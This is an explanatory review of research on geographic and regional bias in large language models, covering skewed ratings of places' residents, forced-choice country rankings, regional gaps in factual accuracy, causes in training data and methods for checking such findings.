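# Geographic and regional bias in large language models: the evidence and the harms

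## What geographic bias is, where it comes from and how it is verified

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give different ratings, facts and advice depending on the place concerned. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) asked six current models to rate the residents of 2,000 locations for intelligence, morality, likability, attractiveness and work ethic. All six tended to rate residents lower in places with higher infant mortality.

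Geographic bias is a systematic difference in a model's errors, ratings or decisions that depends on place. Every model makes scattered mistakes, so one wrong population figure for Lagos is not enough to show bias, but figures that are too low for one African city after another are. Published definitions differ slightly. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) defines it as "systemic errors in geospatial predictions", which fits ratings and facts well but decisions less well. *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) adds that the error must be repeatable and create unfair outcomes. Bias between places within one country is usually called regional bias, though several papers also use that term for countries and continents.

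### Four forms of bias and three kinds of harm

Skewed ratings of places are one form of geographic bias, and they do not always favour rich places over poor ones. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models associated Western industrialised nations with credibility and resilience, but rated prominent military powers, Western or not, worse on the question of who breaches international law.

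Geographic bias can also take the form of unequal factual accuracy. Decoupes and colleagues asked models of the BERT, Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5 generations to name the country in which a given city lies, and found gaps in accuracy between Western countries and several African, Eastern European and Middle Eastern regions. A model may also treat people unequally when making a decision. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt in which a user has time to interview only one of two candidates, one from India and one from the UK, and asks the model which to choose. Because the prompt gives no other information about the candidates, a model that repeatedly favours the same country is choosing by place.

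The remaining form of geographic bias concerns opinion, where a model's answers can match some populations better than others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) had models answer a survey item on a ten-point scale as 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States. One model answered 7 for nearly all of the personas, which is close to the real survey averages for Slovakia (6.4) and the United States (6.7) but far from China's (2.8).

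Researchers classify the possible harms by how they affect people. Representational harm comes from how a model portrays a group, for instance through a stereotype. Allocative harm occurs when a decision leaves people with less money, work or access. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) traces both terms to two works from 2017, and *Insidious by Design* (2026) applies them to the Global South, a loose label for the world's poorer countries. Service-quality harm, a later addition, means a system works less well for some users.

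Skewed ratings can cause representational harm, and also allocative harm if someone uses them to decide where to lend or hire. Unequal accuracy mostly means worse service for some regions, which is sometimes serious. Decoupes and colleagues point out that the regions most exposed to natural disasters are often those the models cover worst. Unequal decisions lead to allocative harm. Mismatched opinions misrepresent a population and poorly serve anyone who relies on the model to learn what that population thinks. These categories overlap. *InsideOut* (2025), which studies models that write interview scripts as an insider to some cultures and an outsider to others, links this pattern to both representational and allocative harm. In every case the test result shows a bias, but there is harm only if the output reached someone.

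A model is not biased for describing a poor place as poor. Given only place names, five of the six models that Wongso and colleagues tested ranked locations by infant mortality almost as published estimates do, with rank correlations of 0.90 or more, where 1 is a perfect match. This knowledge would be useful to a health planner. Bias begins when a model ranks places in much the same order by the intelligence of their residents. Infant mortality reflects living conditions such as clinics, clean water and income, and knowing these conditions does not justify conclusions about residents' intelligence. Manvi and colleagues and Wongso and colleagues therefore treat a constant or random rating as the only unbiased answer to a question about intelligence.

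Research on these patterns in language models is recent. In *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022) generated text with small models such as GPT-2 and BLOOM. The text mentioned people, places and other entities from 246 countries, but about 11.5% of these entities were from the United States. In *HERB*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how much probability models of the BERT generation assigned to sentences of the form "People in [region] are [description]", and how much the results differed between neighbouring regions. They also noted that researchers had already studied regional bias outside computing, in science, economics, agriculture, customer satisfaction and public opinion.

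### How a text predictor comes to rate places

Language models first learn to predict the next piece of a text. Given "People in Norway are", they learn to favor the words that followed similar phrases in the training corpus. This training doesn't separate facts from clichés, because both help with prediction. A model's initial associations with a place therefore summarize the words people have written near its name.

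Direct counts show that the supply of those words is very uneven. English made up about 93% of the training text of GPT-3 and roughly 90% for Llama 2 and Claude 2, according to figures that Nayeem and Rafiei collect in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026). Even mC4, a corpus built to be multilingual, has 2.7 trillion tokens (word pieces) of English and 600,000 of Javanese, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports. Counts by place are harder to get, so Decoupes and colleagues used a proxy. They looked for the names of 4,916 cities in the models' fixed vocabularies, which hold the strings most frequent in training. BERT's vocabulary includes London and Paris but not Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso.

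Two studies examine whether a shortage of training text about a culture or in a variety of English changes a model's output. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) counted how often 110 cultures occur in food-related training documents. The rarer the culture, the more often a model's answers about its food contained items from other cultures, though the link was moderate and had many exceptions (a rank correlation of −0.52). Nayeem and Rafiei compared American and British English at each stage from training data to output. American forms outnumbered British ones in all six pretraining corpora and all 21 later training sets they examined. The software that splits text into tokens generally encoded the American forms more compactly, ten models predicted them more easily, and generated English was American by default. Asking for British English shifted the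 balance but did not always reverse it. The study covers an unusually complete set of stages, but only for spelling and vocabulary, and agreement between stages is weaker evidence than an experiment that alters one of them.

Who writes the text matters as well as how much of it there is, because much of the text about poorer regions comes from elsewhere. The best-documented case is Wikipedia, which is widely used in training corpora. Research from 2014 at the Oxford Internet Institute found that only 16% of Wikipedia's content about Sub-Saharan Africa came from the region. A related analysis by the institute put the local share of edits at around 25% for Sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, and Latin America, and at around 75% for Europe, Oceania and North America. *Not at Home on the Range* (2019) cites a finding that articles on places in poorer countries also refer to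 fewer local sources. These counts are old, and they don't measure whether outsiders write more harshly, which is plausible but only an inference.

Some of the local text comes from governments. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web text for training language models. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues conclude from six studies that such material already affects model output. They compared countries and found that answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. They call this result correlational and studied the influence further. The paper's audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete state-media phrases at substantially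 higher rates than the models in the paper.

After pretraining, developers train the model again on sample answers and reward the replies they prefer, including refusals. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, compared successive stages of this later training within model families. Refusals of sensitive survey questions increased with each stage and were unevenly distributed across 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. State rules can have a similar effect. China requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains. Later training can also bias a model's ratings. Wongso and colleagues traced most of the bias in the open-weight models they tested (those anyone can download and run) to the general-purpose models from which these were adapted. But one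 of those general-purpose models, Gemma 4, was nearly unbiased on attractiveness and morality, while two models that other developers had adapted from it were clearly biased on both.

Researchers have measured the counts of text, the refusals and some of the effects on wording, but they have only inferred the full causal path from the text about a place to a low rating of its people. Manvi et al. and Wongso et al. compared ratings with infant mortality, not with training documents. Settling this would require training two otherwise identical models on different text about the same places and comparing their ratings.

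### Checks on a finding

The simplest check is to compare the model's answer with a benchmark value, such as a measured fact, a realised outcome or a survey result. Ratings are usually compared using Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation that depends only on the order of the numbers. As an invented example, suppose a model rates five countries for infant mortality on a scale from 0 to 9.9.

| Country | Rank in official data (1 = lowest) | Model's rating | Rank by rating | Squared difference |
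|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Chile | 2 | 3.1 | 3 | 1 |
| Brazil | 3 | 2.8 | 2 | 1 |
| India | 4 | 7.4 | 5 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 5 | 6.9 | 4 | 1 |

With no ties, the formula for $n$ items is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and an exact reversal gives −1. Five countries prove little, because 8 of the 120 possible orders reach 0.8 or better by luck, and a serious rating study needs far more places.

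Rank correlation ignores how far apart the ratings are. If the model had kept the same order but rated every place between 5.00 and 5.04, ρ would still be 0.8. Manvi and colleagues therefore multiply ρ by the average spread of the ratings and by the square of the share of questions answered. But this score can be close to zero even when a model ranks places in a biased order. Wongso and colleagues found this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which rated almost every location about 5.0 for intelligence. Its bias score was close to zero, yet the tiny differences between its ratings still followed infant mortality. A developer who reported only the score would have missed this ranking, which matters to anyone who uses a model to sort places.

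Questions that force a choice between two options need to be asked in both orders, which is called counterbalancing, because models often favour an option for its position in the list. If a model always picks the first option, it answers "India or the UK?" with India and "the UK or India?" with the UK, and the two answers cancel out. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* did not use this control. It put 100 prompts to ten models from 2024, once each, and scored each model by how often it named any region at all. GPT-3.5 did so in 95 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25. A model that always chose the first-named country would have earned the maximum score without favouring any country, so the scores measure how readily a model chooses, not which places it favours.

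Running each prompt only once is also a weakness. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a single answer can't show whether a model picks the UK 95% of the time or 55% of the time. Repeating the prompt can show this, and rewording it helps check whether the result depends on one phrase.

A placebo test removes the supposed cause and checks whether the effect goes away. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, told five models which country the user was in and then asked for things unrelated to geography, such as a metaphor about time. In Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the share of answers that mentioned a place rose from 0.04% without any location to 31.7% with a country in both the system instructions and a user profile. When Col and Chan replaced the country with the word "Unknown", the share fell to 2.86%, still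 72 times the starting level, and some answers included phrases like "the kingdom of Unknown". Most of the effect depended on the country, but part came from the mere presence of a location field. Without the placebo test, researchers would have attributed that part to the country too.

As a control, Manvi and colleagues asked for ratings of solar neutrino flux, a stream of particles from the sun that has almost nothing to do with where people live. The models showed little agreement on these ratings, which makes their agreement on morality harder to dismiss as a quirk of the rating format. Wongso and colleagues used shuffling for a similar purpose in a separate test of image recognition. A model that is wrong almost everywhere will seem to have clusters of errors on any map, so they randomly reassigned the errors to locations, recomputed the clustering and subtracted the result from the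 original measurement.

The hardest check is to separate the effect of place from the effects of other factors that vary with it. Wongso and colleagues used infant mortality as their only measure of living conditions, which leaves open whether the models respond to poverty itself or to something else that poor regions share. Col and Chan tested whether several measures correlated with the rate of stray place references. National income and internet use showed no significant correlation, and enrolment in higher education showed a weak negative one (ρ = −0.20).

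The effect of the prompt's language also has to be separated from the effect of the place it asks about, and results differ by task. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework* reports that country maps looked much the same whether the prompts were in English, Russian or Chinese, which suggests that the differences between countries came from the place rather than the language. Waight and colleagues, by contrast, got more positive answers about China's institutions in Chinese than in English. Comparisons of models from different countries are even harder to interpret, because a developer's region affects the training data, the supported languages and the moderation rules at once. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* acknowledges that these factors are hard to separate.

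Institution names can also confound country with fame. MIT and the University of Nairobi differ in both, so if swapping one name for the other on a manuscript changes a model's output, either difference could be the cause. A better design would compare a famous and an obscure university within one country, and then obscure universities across countries.

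## Asking models to rate and rank places

The most direct test for geographic bias is to ask a model to rate a place or choose between two places. Manvi and colleagues established the method for rating studies in 2024. In November 2026, Wongso and colleagues reused the 2,000 locations and most of the prompt from that work.

### Turning coordinates into ratings

Each prompt in the 2024 study first instructs the model to treat the location as a random draw from all inhabited places on Earth, rate it relative to the rest, and answer with a single number. The prompt then gives the coordinates, an address, a list of nearby places with their distances, and a topic to rate from 0.0 to 9.9. GPT-4 Turbo answered 9.5 for the topic "Population Density" at a point in midtown Manhattan. The 2,000 locations favour populated areas but are far enough apart to cover the globe.

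Manvi and colleagues score the answers in two ways. The first takes the model's most probable rating. The second, available for only two of their five models, calculates an expected value by averaging the possible first digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If a model puts 60% on 5 and 40% on 6, the most probable digit is 5 but the expected value is 5.4. The expected value therefore shows small differences that taking only the most probable digit would hide.

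They first tested whether the models could rank places accurately on six measured facts. The best rank correlations ranged from 0.78, for the share of built-up land, to 0.89, for average temperature. The models tended to rank Africa and India too low for population density, and South and Southeast Asia too low for infant mortality.

The models then rated residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic in response to the same prompts. Ratings were low across most of Africa and parts of the Middle East and South Asia, and high in North America, Europe, Australia and parts of East Asia. They rose with infant survival, with a rank correlation of up to 0.70 (GPT-3.5 Turbo on intelligence, using expected values). Infant survival predicted the ratings better than population density, night-time light or built-up land did.

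Most of this seems to depend on the country and the state or province. When Manvi and colleagues deleted the address, the correlation for GPT-3.5's attractiveness ratings fell from 0.50 to 0.34, and adding back only the state and country raised it to 0.49. But the model also distinguished between cities within the San Francisco Bay Area, rating residents of Oakland as less intelligent than those of wealthier Palo Alto and Menlo Park.

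### The bias score, with numbers

In symbols, the bias score that Manvi and colleagues use to compare models is:

$$B = \rho \times \text{MAD} \times a^2$$

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant survival. MAD, the mean absolute deviation, is the average distance of the ratings from their mean. Ratings of 5.3, 5.9 and 6.7 have a MAD of 0.49, while ratings of 3.3, 6.7 and 9.5 have a MAD of 2.13, although both sets put the three places in the same order. The factor a is the share of questions the model answered, and squaring it makes refusals bring the score even closer to zero. A score of zero means no measured bias, and a positive score means higher ratings for places where more infants survive.

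| Model and trait | ρ | MAD | Answer rate | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, morality | 0.63 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, intelligence | 0.62 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, intelligence | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, morality | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Mixtral's score is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.67², or 0.19. It ranked places no more fairly than GPT-3.5, but it declined to answer a third of the time, which lowered its score. If it had answered every question with the same pattern of ratings, it would have scored 0.42, worse than GPT-3.5.

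GPT-4 Turbo's near-zero score depends on how the ratings are read. Using the expected rating instead of the most probable one raises its correlation on morality from 0.10 to 0.55, but raises the score only from 0.01 to about 0.06, because the ratings barely differ from each other. The score is therefore a reasonable guide to how much bias a reader would see in a single answer but, as with GPT-6 Luna, not to how the model orders places.

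### Twenty million forced choices

In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) had a model choose between two places instead of rating them. Between March and May 2025 they sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used eight lists of places: 197 countries, the states of the US and Brazil, 91 US cities, 79 UK cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. For each list they asked 311 questions, such as which of two countries is safer or has smellier people. In a standing instruction, they told the model to reply with only a name and added, "You have to pick one."

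Every pair appeared in both orders because, in early tests, the model always picked the first country on some questions. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose its rival both times, and scored nothing if the two answers conflicted. For countries, the method takes 38,612 queries per question and gives scores between −196 and 196.

The researchers could not reduce the number of queries by inferring some results from others, because the model might choose A over B and B over C, but then C over A. A final ranking therefore looks more consistent than the choices used to produce it.

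On "Where is smarter", the model placed every high-income country in the top group, along with China and India. African countries other than Tunisia and South Africa were mid-range at best, and Chad came last. Within Brazil, the model ranked São Paulo and the Federal District high on the same question and the northern states of Amazonas and Maranhão far lower. On happiness, it ranked US states on the Pacific coast and in New England above those in the Deep South. The article does not discuss the rankings of the 91 US cities, which are on the project's website. In all three neighbourhood studies, the model rated people in whiter or richer areas as more beautiful, and its answers about ugliness, ignorance and smell followed the same pattern.

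Some of these questions can be partly answered with official data. A safety ranking that follows wealth could be roughly right, and Kerche and colleagues decline to call their rankings correct or incorrect. The questions about intelligence and beauty give clearer evidence of bias.

Contests also don't show how strong a preference is. The researchers set the model to give its most likely answer almost every time, so a country it favours by 51 to 49 wins as reliably as one it favours by 99 to 1. Even a model that rated every country very close to 5.0 could therefore produce a full ranking of 197 countries.

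### Five proposed causes

Kerche and colleagues explain their maps with five overlapping biases.

| Bias | Proposed cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Training text covers some places far better than others | France ranks first for bread; sub-Saharan Africa ranks low despite breads such as kisra |
| Pattern | The model repeats word pairings that are frequent | Countries that writers often call smart rank high on "Where is smarter" |
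| Averaging | Many sources collapse into one dominant theme | Iran ranks first for poetry, on the fame of Rumi and Hafez |
| Trope | Familiar clichés fill in for evidence | Costa Rica, home of the slogan "pura vida", has the best "vibes" |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for something vague | The US and Israel rank high on entrepreneurial spirit, which the researchers link to venture capital |

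The typology is useful for generating hypotheses but weaker as an explanation, because the evidence for it consists of the model's answers and the researchers' reading of them. The researchers did not count training text or correlate the rankings with other statistics, and they describe their analysis as interpretive. They also use thin coverage to explain both why much of Africa ranks low for art and why Iran ranks high for poetry, where one strong association has little competition. The typology needs a way to predict which of these outcomes thin coverage will produce.

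The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* makes a stronger claim that has the same gap. To show amplification, a study would have to compare the model's rankings with those implied by its training text, or with people's own opinions. The audit makes neither comparison, so it supports only the claim that ChatGPT repeats these inequalities.

### Does forcing a choice create the opinion?

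Kerche and colleagues accept that forcing a model to choose between places suppresses nuance and may hide the effect of measures against bias. When they asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world without forcing a choice, it gave a long answer with several criteria. Few people would ask a chatbot which of two countries has stupider inhabitants, and the chatbot might not pick one unless forced to.

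*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* measures how often models name a region when asked to pick one. Most of its published examples demand a single-word answer, but the model can still say that it doesn't know. In tests run from July to September 2024, scores on the paper's ten-point FAZE scale ranged from 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 9.5 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o scored 5.8, meaning that it named a region on 58 of the 100 questions. A forced-choice ranking would therefore reflect how GPT-3.5 normally responds, but users would rarely see such behaviour from a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

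But pressure to answer explains only why a model answers at all, not why its answers correlate with infant survival or why Chad ranks last for intelligence. If forced answers were arbitrary, the maps should show no such pattern.

In a small experiment, Manvi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to go to Africa or Europe for various purposes, ten times each. It chose Africa in all 30 answers about safaris, wildlife and deserts, and Europe in all 50 about meeting likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working people. The question always named Africa first, but a preference for one position can't explain answers that change with the purpose.

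In another test, GPT-3.5 answered five open-ended requests to list countries for someone who wanted, for example, kind neighbours or a loving spouse. Across 50 answers, countries with higher infant survival tended to appear more often (rank correlation 0.56). The countries mentioned had a median of 3.15 infant deaths per 1,000 births, compared with 14 for those left out. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because most of the requests concerned where to live or travel, and a model could reasonably suggest comfortable countries to someone planning a move.

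Researchers can also test models by asking for stories instead of judgements. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma, two South African academics, gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot two story openings with 12 different names between September 2025 and February 2026, producing 96 stories. Characters with Black African names typically lived in townships or on the edge of a city and struggled with money. Characters with Afrikaner names had bursaries and plans. ChatGPT gave Schalk a timeline that ended with joining the engineering society, while Mthokozisi whispered encouragement to himself before facing the day. Given only the name Sioux McKenna, ChatGPT set the story in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna repeated the prompt from a logged-in account, the character became a researcher in Makhanda, the South African town where she works.

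McKenna and Tshuma also asked each chatbot four questions about development. All 16 answers drew on mainstream development economics. None mentioned the argument, associated with Walter Rodney, that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment, and only one mentioned Dambisa Moyo's critique of aid.

The study's 112 outputs are too few to show how common these patterns are. The names also signal race, gender, language and class, so the stories don't isolate the effect of place. The two authors interpreted the texts themselves and call the findings suggestive. Still, the study adds evidence that the associations can appear when nobody asks for a ranking. Forced choice is therefore a fair way to detect an ordering, though it shows little about how strong the ordering is or how often users encounter it.

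### What refusals hide

In the GPT-4o-mini audit, about 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. The share was highest for questions about stupidity, ugliness and laziness, and lowest for questions about topics such as safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that developers trained the model to avoid insulting individuals. If so, the training left an obvious gap, because a model that won't say who is stupid will still rank countries by who is "smarter". The 16% figure also combines refusals, which may come from safety training, with ties, which may only mean that the model picked whichever name came first.

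In *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2024) told four models to answer as a person from each of 193 countries. They asked which nation came to mind for adjectives such as "brutal", and counted refusals separately from other answers. Their analysis used equal numbers of positive and negative adjectives. GPT-4o refused 6.56% of the time, almost always when the adjective was negative. These refusals prevent some negative associations, but they don't change which countries get praise or attention. The United Nations group of Western European and other states still received 41.6% of GPT-4o's answers, and African states received 8%.

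In all four models, Eastern European states had the lowest share of positive mentions, below much poorer African states. Russia did especially badly. A comparison with infant mortality would largely miss this bias, as it would the poor marks for military powers in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework*.

Refusals can also distort the bias score. Wongso and colleagues reworded the intelligence question for 500 locations. When they reversed the scale, so that 0.0 meant the highest intelligence, GPT-6 Luna's answer rate on prompts with coordinates dropped from 90% to 39%. The absolute correlation with infant mortality barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.49. The bias score calculated from these figures falls by nearly three-quarters, from about 0.039 to 0.010, although the ranking did not improve. Studies should report the correlation, the spread and the answer rate separately. Ideally, they should also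 report the answer rate by region, because a model that refuses mainly when asked about poor places may look less biased with those places missing from the results.

### Judging cities without their names

A low rating for a named city could reflect what people have written about it or what the city is like. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models*, separated the two by removing the names. They gave ten small open-weight models measurements from 2,000 real urban centres and asked them to rate each centre from 1 to 7 on how typical it was of what people mean by a city. The 40 kinds of measurement included population, road density and tree height.

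The city the models treat as typical is well developed and has about 500,000 residents, while the median urban centre in the data has 110,000. Philadelphia and San Antonio ranked highest overall, and Tataouine in Tunisia and Bannu in Pakistan were among the lowest.

European and North American cities therefore got higher typicality scores from the models, but much of this advantage disappeared once Liu and colleagues allowed for differences between the cities. The table gives each region's average typicality in percentile points above the global median, excluding the measurements of size itself.

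| Allowing for | Europe | Northern America |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +14.1 | +10.3 |
| Population, built-up area and density | +10.2 | +1.5 |
| The same, plus human development | +4.2 | −2.3 |

Human development here is an index of income, education and life expectancy. Adjusting for population alone barely changed the regional order. Adjusting for all the size measures together removed most of North America's lead, and development accounted for much of Europe's.

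Adjusting for size or wealth can show what a bias is based on, but not whether it is acceptable, which depends on what the model is asked to rate. Size is part of what the word "city" means, so a model that rates large places as more typical cities is not treating small places unfairly. Wealth is a harder case, since a poor city is just as much a city as a rich one. If adjusting for wealth also shrank the differences in ratings of residents' intelligence, the model would still be biased, because it would be judging people by how rich their surroundings are, which is the bias that the test looks for.

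The models also tended to rate the same cities as typical and desirable. In the 16 of 60 cases where Liu and colleagues could measure both ratings reliably, the rank correlations between the two were above 0.9. A planner who asked one of these models to describe an ordinary city might get a description of a rich one.

Most of the same team tested models on photographs in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Three multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, described 3,000 street scenes, first with a neutral prompt and then from the viewpoint of each of seven world regions. The neutral descriptions were closest in meaning to those written from a European and North American viewpoint, with an average distance of 0.134 on the paper's scale, against 0.174 for the other six viewpoints. This comparison shows which region's viewpoint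 the neutral descriptions most resemble, but it doesn't measure whether the models described any place unfavourably.

In the neutral descriptions, nine of the ten world regions described least positively were in the Global South, as the paper defines it, but so were five of the ten described most positively. Controlling for the scenes' appearance narrowed some of the gaps, with Western Africa rising from 0.798 to 0.848 on the sentiment scale, but the regional pattern remained.

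### Can training remove the bias?

Kerche and colleagues call bias "an intrinsic feature of generative AI". They argue that wealthy countries produced most of the books, newspapers and web pages from which models learn what places are like, and that better fairness metrics do not change who wrote this material. They recommend remedies, including independent audits and paid partnerships with local archives, but expect these at best to reduce the harm.

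It is well documented that the record is uneven, but that doesn't mean every model shows the same bias in its answers, and an audit of one model can't establish that. The audit took all its rankings from GPT-4o-mini and checked one question against the larger GPT-4o.

Bias scores differ widely between models. In the 2024 study, the average score over the five traits ranged from 0.09 for Llama 2 70B to 0.54 for Gemini Pro. In November 2026, Wongso and colleagues measured absolute scores on intelligence of 0.05 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.84 for KnowLine-31B-Gen1. Models that learned from broadly similar text should not differ this much if that text alone determined their scores.

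That is good evidence that a developer's choices matter, but weaker evidence that training removes the bias. The models also differ in data, size and purpose, and a model can have a low bias score because it knows less about places. Llama 2 had the lowest average in 2024, but it was also worst or tied for worst of the five models on all six measured facts. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest bias score on intelligence in 2026 but was the least accurate on infant mortality, with a correlation of 0.59 from place names, while the other five models reached at least 0.90. Training that discouraged judgements about people may also have weakened useful knowledge about places, but with so few models that is only a guess.

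The ordering also persists in the models that look least biased. GPT-4 Turbo's expected values and the tiny differences between GPT-6 Luna's ratings both still follow infant mortality. Luna's ratings stayed close together under several new wordings, so their narrow spread doesn't seem specific to the published test. Training appears to have narrowed the spread of these models' ratings without changing which places rate higher.

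Newer models still show this bias. Wongso and colleagues tested mainly decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and three of the six showed more bias on intelligence than Gemini Pro had in 2024. Gemma 4, a general-purpose model, also showed more, with an absolute score of 0.73, but it was almost neutral on attractiveness, at 0.01. This difference suggests that whatever reduced the bias worked topic by topic.

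"Intrinsic" is therefore too strong a word for the bias users see, though the evidence doesn't rule it out for the model's underlying ranking of places. A controlled experiment could settle more of this question than further comparisons between companies' models. Researchers would train a copy of one model not to judge people by where they live, then compare its expected ratings with the original's on traits and wordings left out of the training. If the copy's ratings on those new traits no longer correlated with infant mortality, and its factual knowledge stayed intact, it would be hard to maintain that the bias can't be corrected.

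## Checking what models say about countries against the record

A question about a country's fertility rate has a published answer, unlike a question about how smart its residents are. Researchers can therefore ask a model the same factual question about many countries and compare each reply with a benchmark. The benchmark may be an official statistic, a fact-checker's verdict, an expert score or, for a forecast about a company, the eventual result.

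A model that fails to answer a question correctly may give a wrong figure, talk around the question, or reply "I don't know." A wrong figure misleads the user, but a user who gets "I don't know" at least knows to look elsewhere. In this invented example, two models each answer 100 questions about Europe and 100 about Africa.

| Model and region | Right | Wrong | Vague | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
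| Model A, Europe | 60 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| Model A, Africa | 60 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| Model B, Europe | 85 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Model B, Africa | 35 | 15 | 10 | 40 |

Both models are right 60% of the time overall, but Model B is right far more often about Europe than about Africa. Model B also gives fewer wrong figures about Africa than Model A does, because it refuses so often, and accuracy alone does not show this. When Model B does give a figure about Africa, it is right 70% of the time (35 of 50), almost the same as Model A's 71% (60 of 85). A health ministry in Africa would therefore get fewer correct figures from Model B, but also fewer wrong ones.

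Averages hide even more when the questions are unevenly spread across regions. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists, models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian content. But 78% of the questions come from North American content, so the overall score barely reflects those weaker results.

### Official statistics

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and access to electricity, for about 200 countries. They measured each error as

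$$\frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the model's figure and $b$ the World Bank's. If a country has 10 million people and the model answers 8 million, the error is 0.2. The average error was about 0.32 for North America and for Europe and Central Asia, and roughly 1.5 times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa. Moayeri and colleagues left out the 11% or so of replies that yielded no usable number, so their result concerns wrong figures and not refusals.

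Models released in 2026 still show a gap. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 100 questions, mostly about population and health. They asked each question about Nigeria, the UK and the US, in English and four Nigerian languages. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers by the language of the question.

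| Country | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| UK | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| US | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

This grid separates a lack of knowledge about a country from weakness in a language. In English, accuracy was 29 points lower for questions about Nigeria than for questions about the UK. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered accuracy on the Nigeria questions by only 9 points. Letting the models reply in English to questions in the Nigerian languages changed their accuracy by less than two points, so difficulty in wording the answer explains little of the failure. The three strongest models got 66% to 79% of the UK and US questions right, but no model exceeded 31% on Nigeria in any language. Two small models that developers had adapted to African languages did worse, with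 at most 15%.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 96% of questions about culture and 98% of those about politics, but only 26% of those about statistics, so a test without statistical questions would have made the model seem to know Africa better than it did.

The Nigerian result depends heavily on one report, since 81 of the 100 questions draw on the 2024 Demographic and Health Survey. A model that had learned little from that report would get most of the questions wrong. Afolabi and colleagues argue that the survey's recency doesn't explain the result, because the models did just as badly on Nigeria's 2006 census, but only three questions concern that census. They suspect instead that models learn little from figures in the tables of PDF reports. The 54-country test uses a wider range of data and gives a similar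 result, though it has no matching questions about rich countries.

Models also get rich countries' statistics wrong, so low accuracy on African statistics is not evidence of geographic bias until someone has asked the same questions about other places. In *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on official data. They asked ChatGPT for the growth rates of the G7 economies as given in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. According to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), ChatGPT was right 34% of the time when they repeated the request within one conversation and 17% of the time in separate conversations.

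### Wrong figures and admitted ignorance

Hung (2026), in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, asked Llama-3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, for eight AI governance statistics on each of 213 countries and territories, including private investment in AI and the number of AI patents. Only 11.4% of the 1,704 replies gave a number or specific fact. Another 44.0% were statements that the model had no data, and 43.8% were general remarks. Hung calls the 11.4% "factual" but did not check whether they were true, so the audit does not measure accuracy.

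Hung also asked for values for 2025, which a model released in 2024 could not have learned, so admitting ignorance was the best possible reply. Ten of the 30 places with the most admissions of ignorance are in Sub-Saharan Africa. Hung reads this as a failure to recognise the Global South, but it could equally mean that the model's replies about those countries were more honest. The rates are also unstable, because with eight questions per country, a single reply shifts a country's rate by 12.5 points. Angola is among both the 30 places with the most admissions of ignorance and the 20 with the most specific answers.

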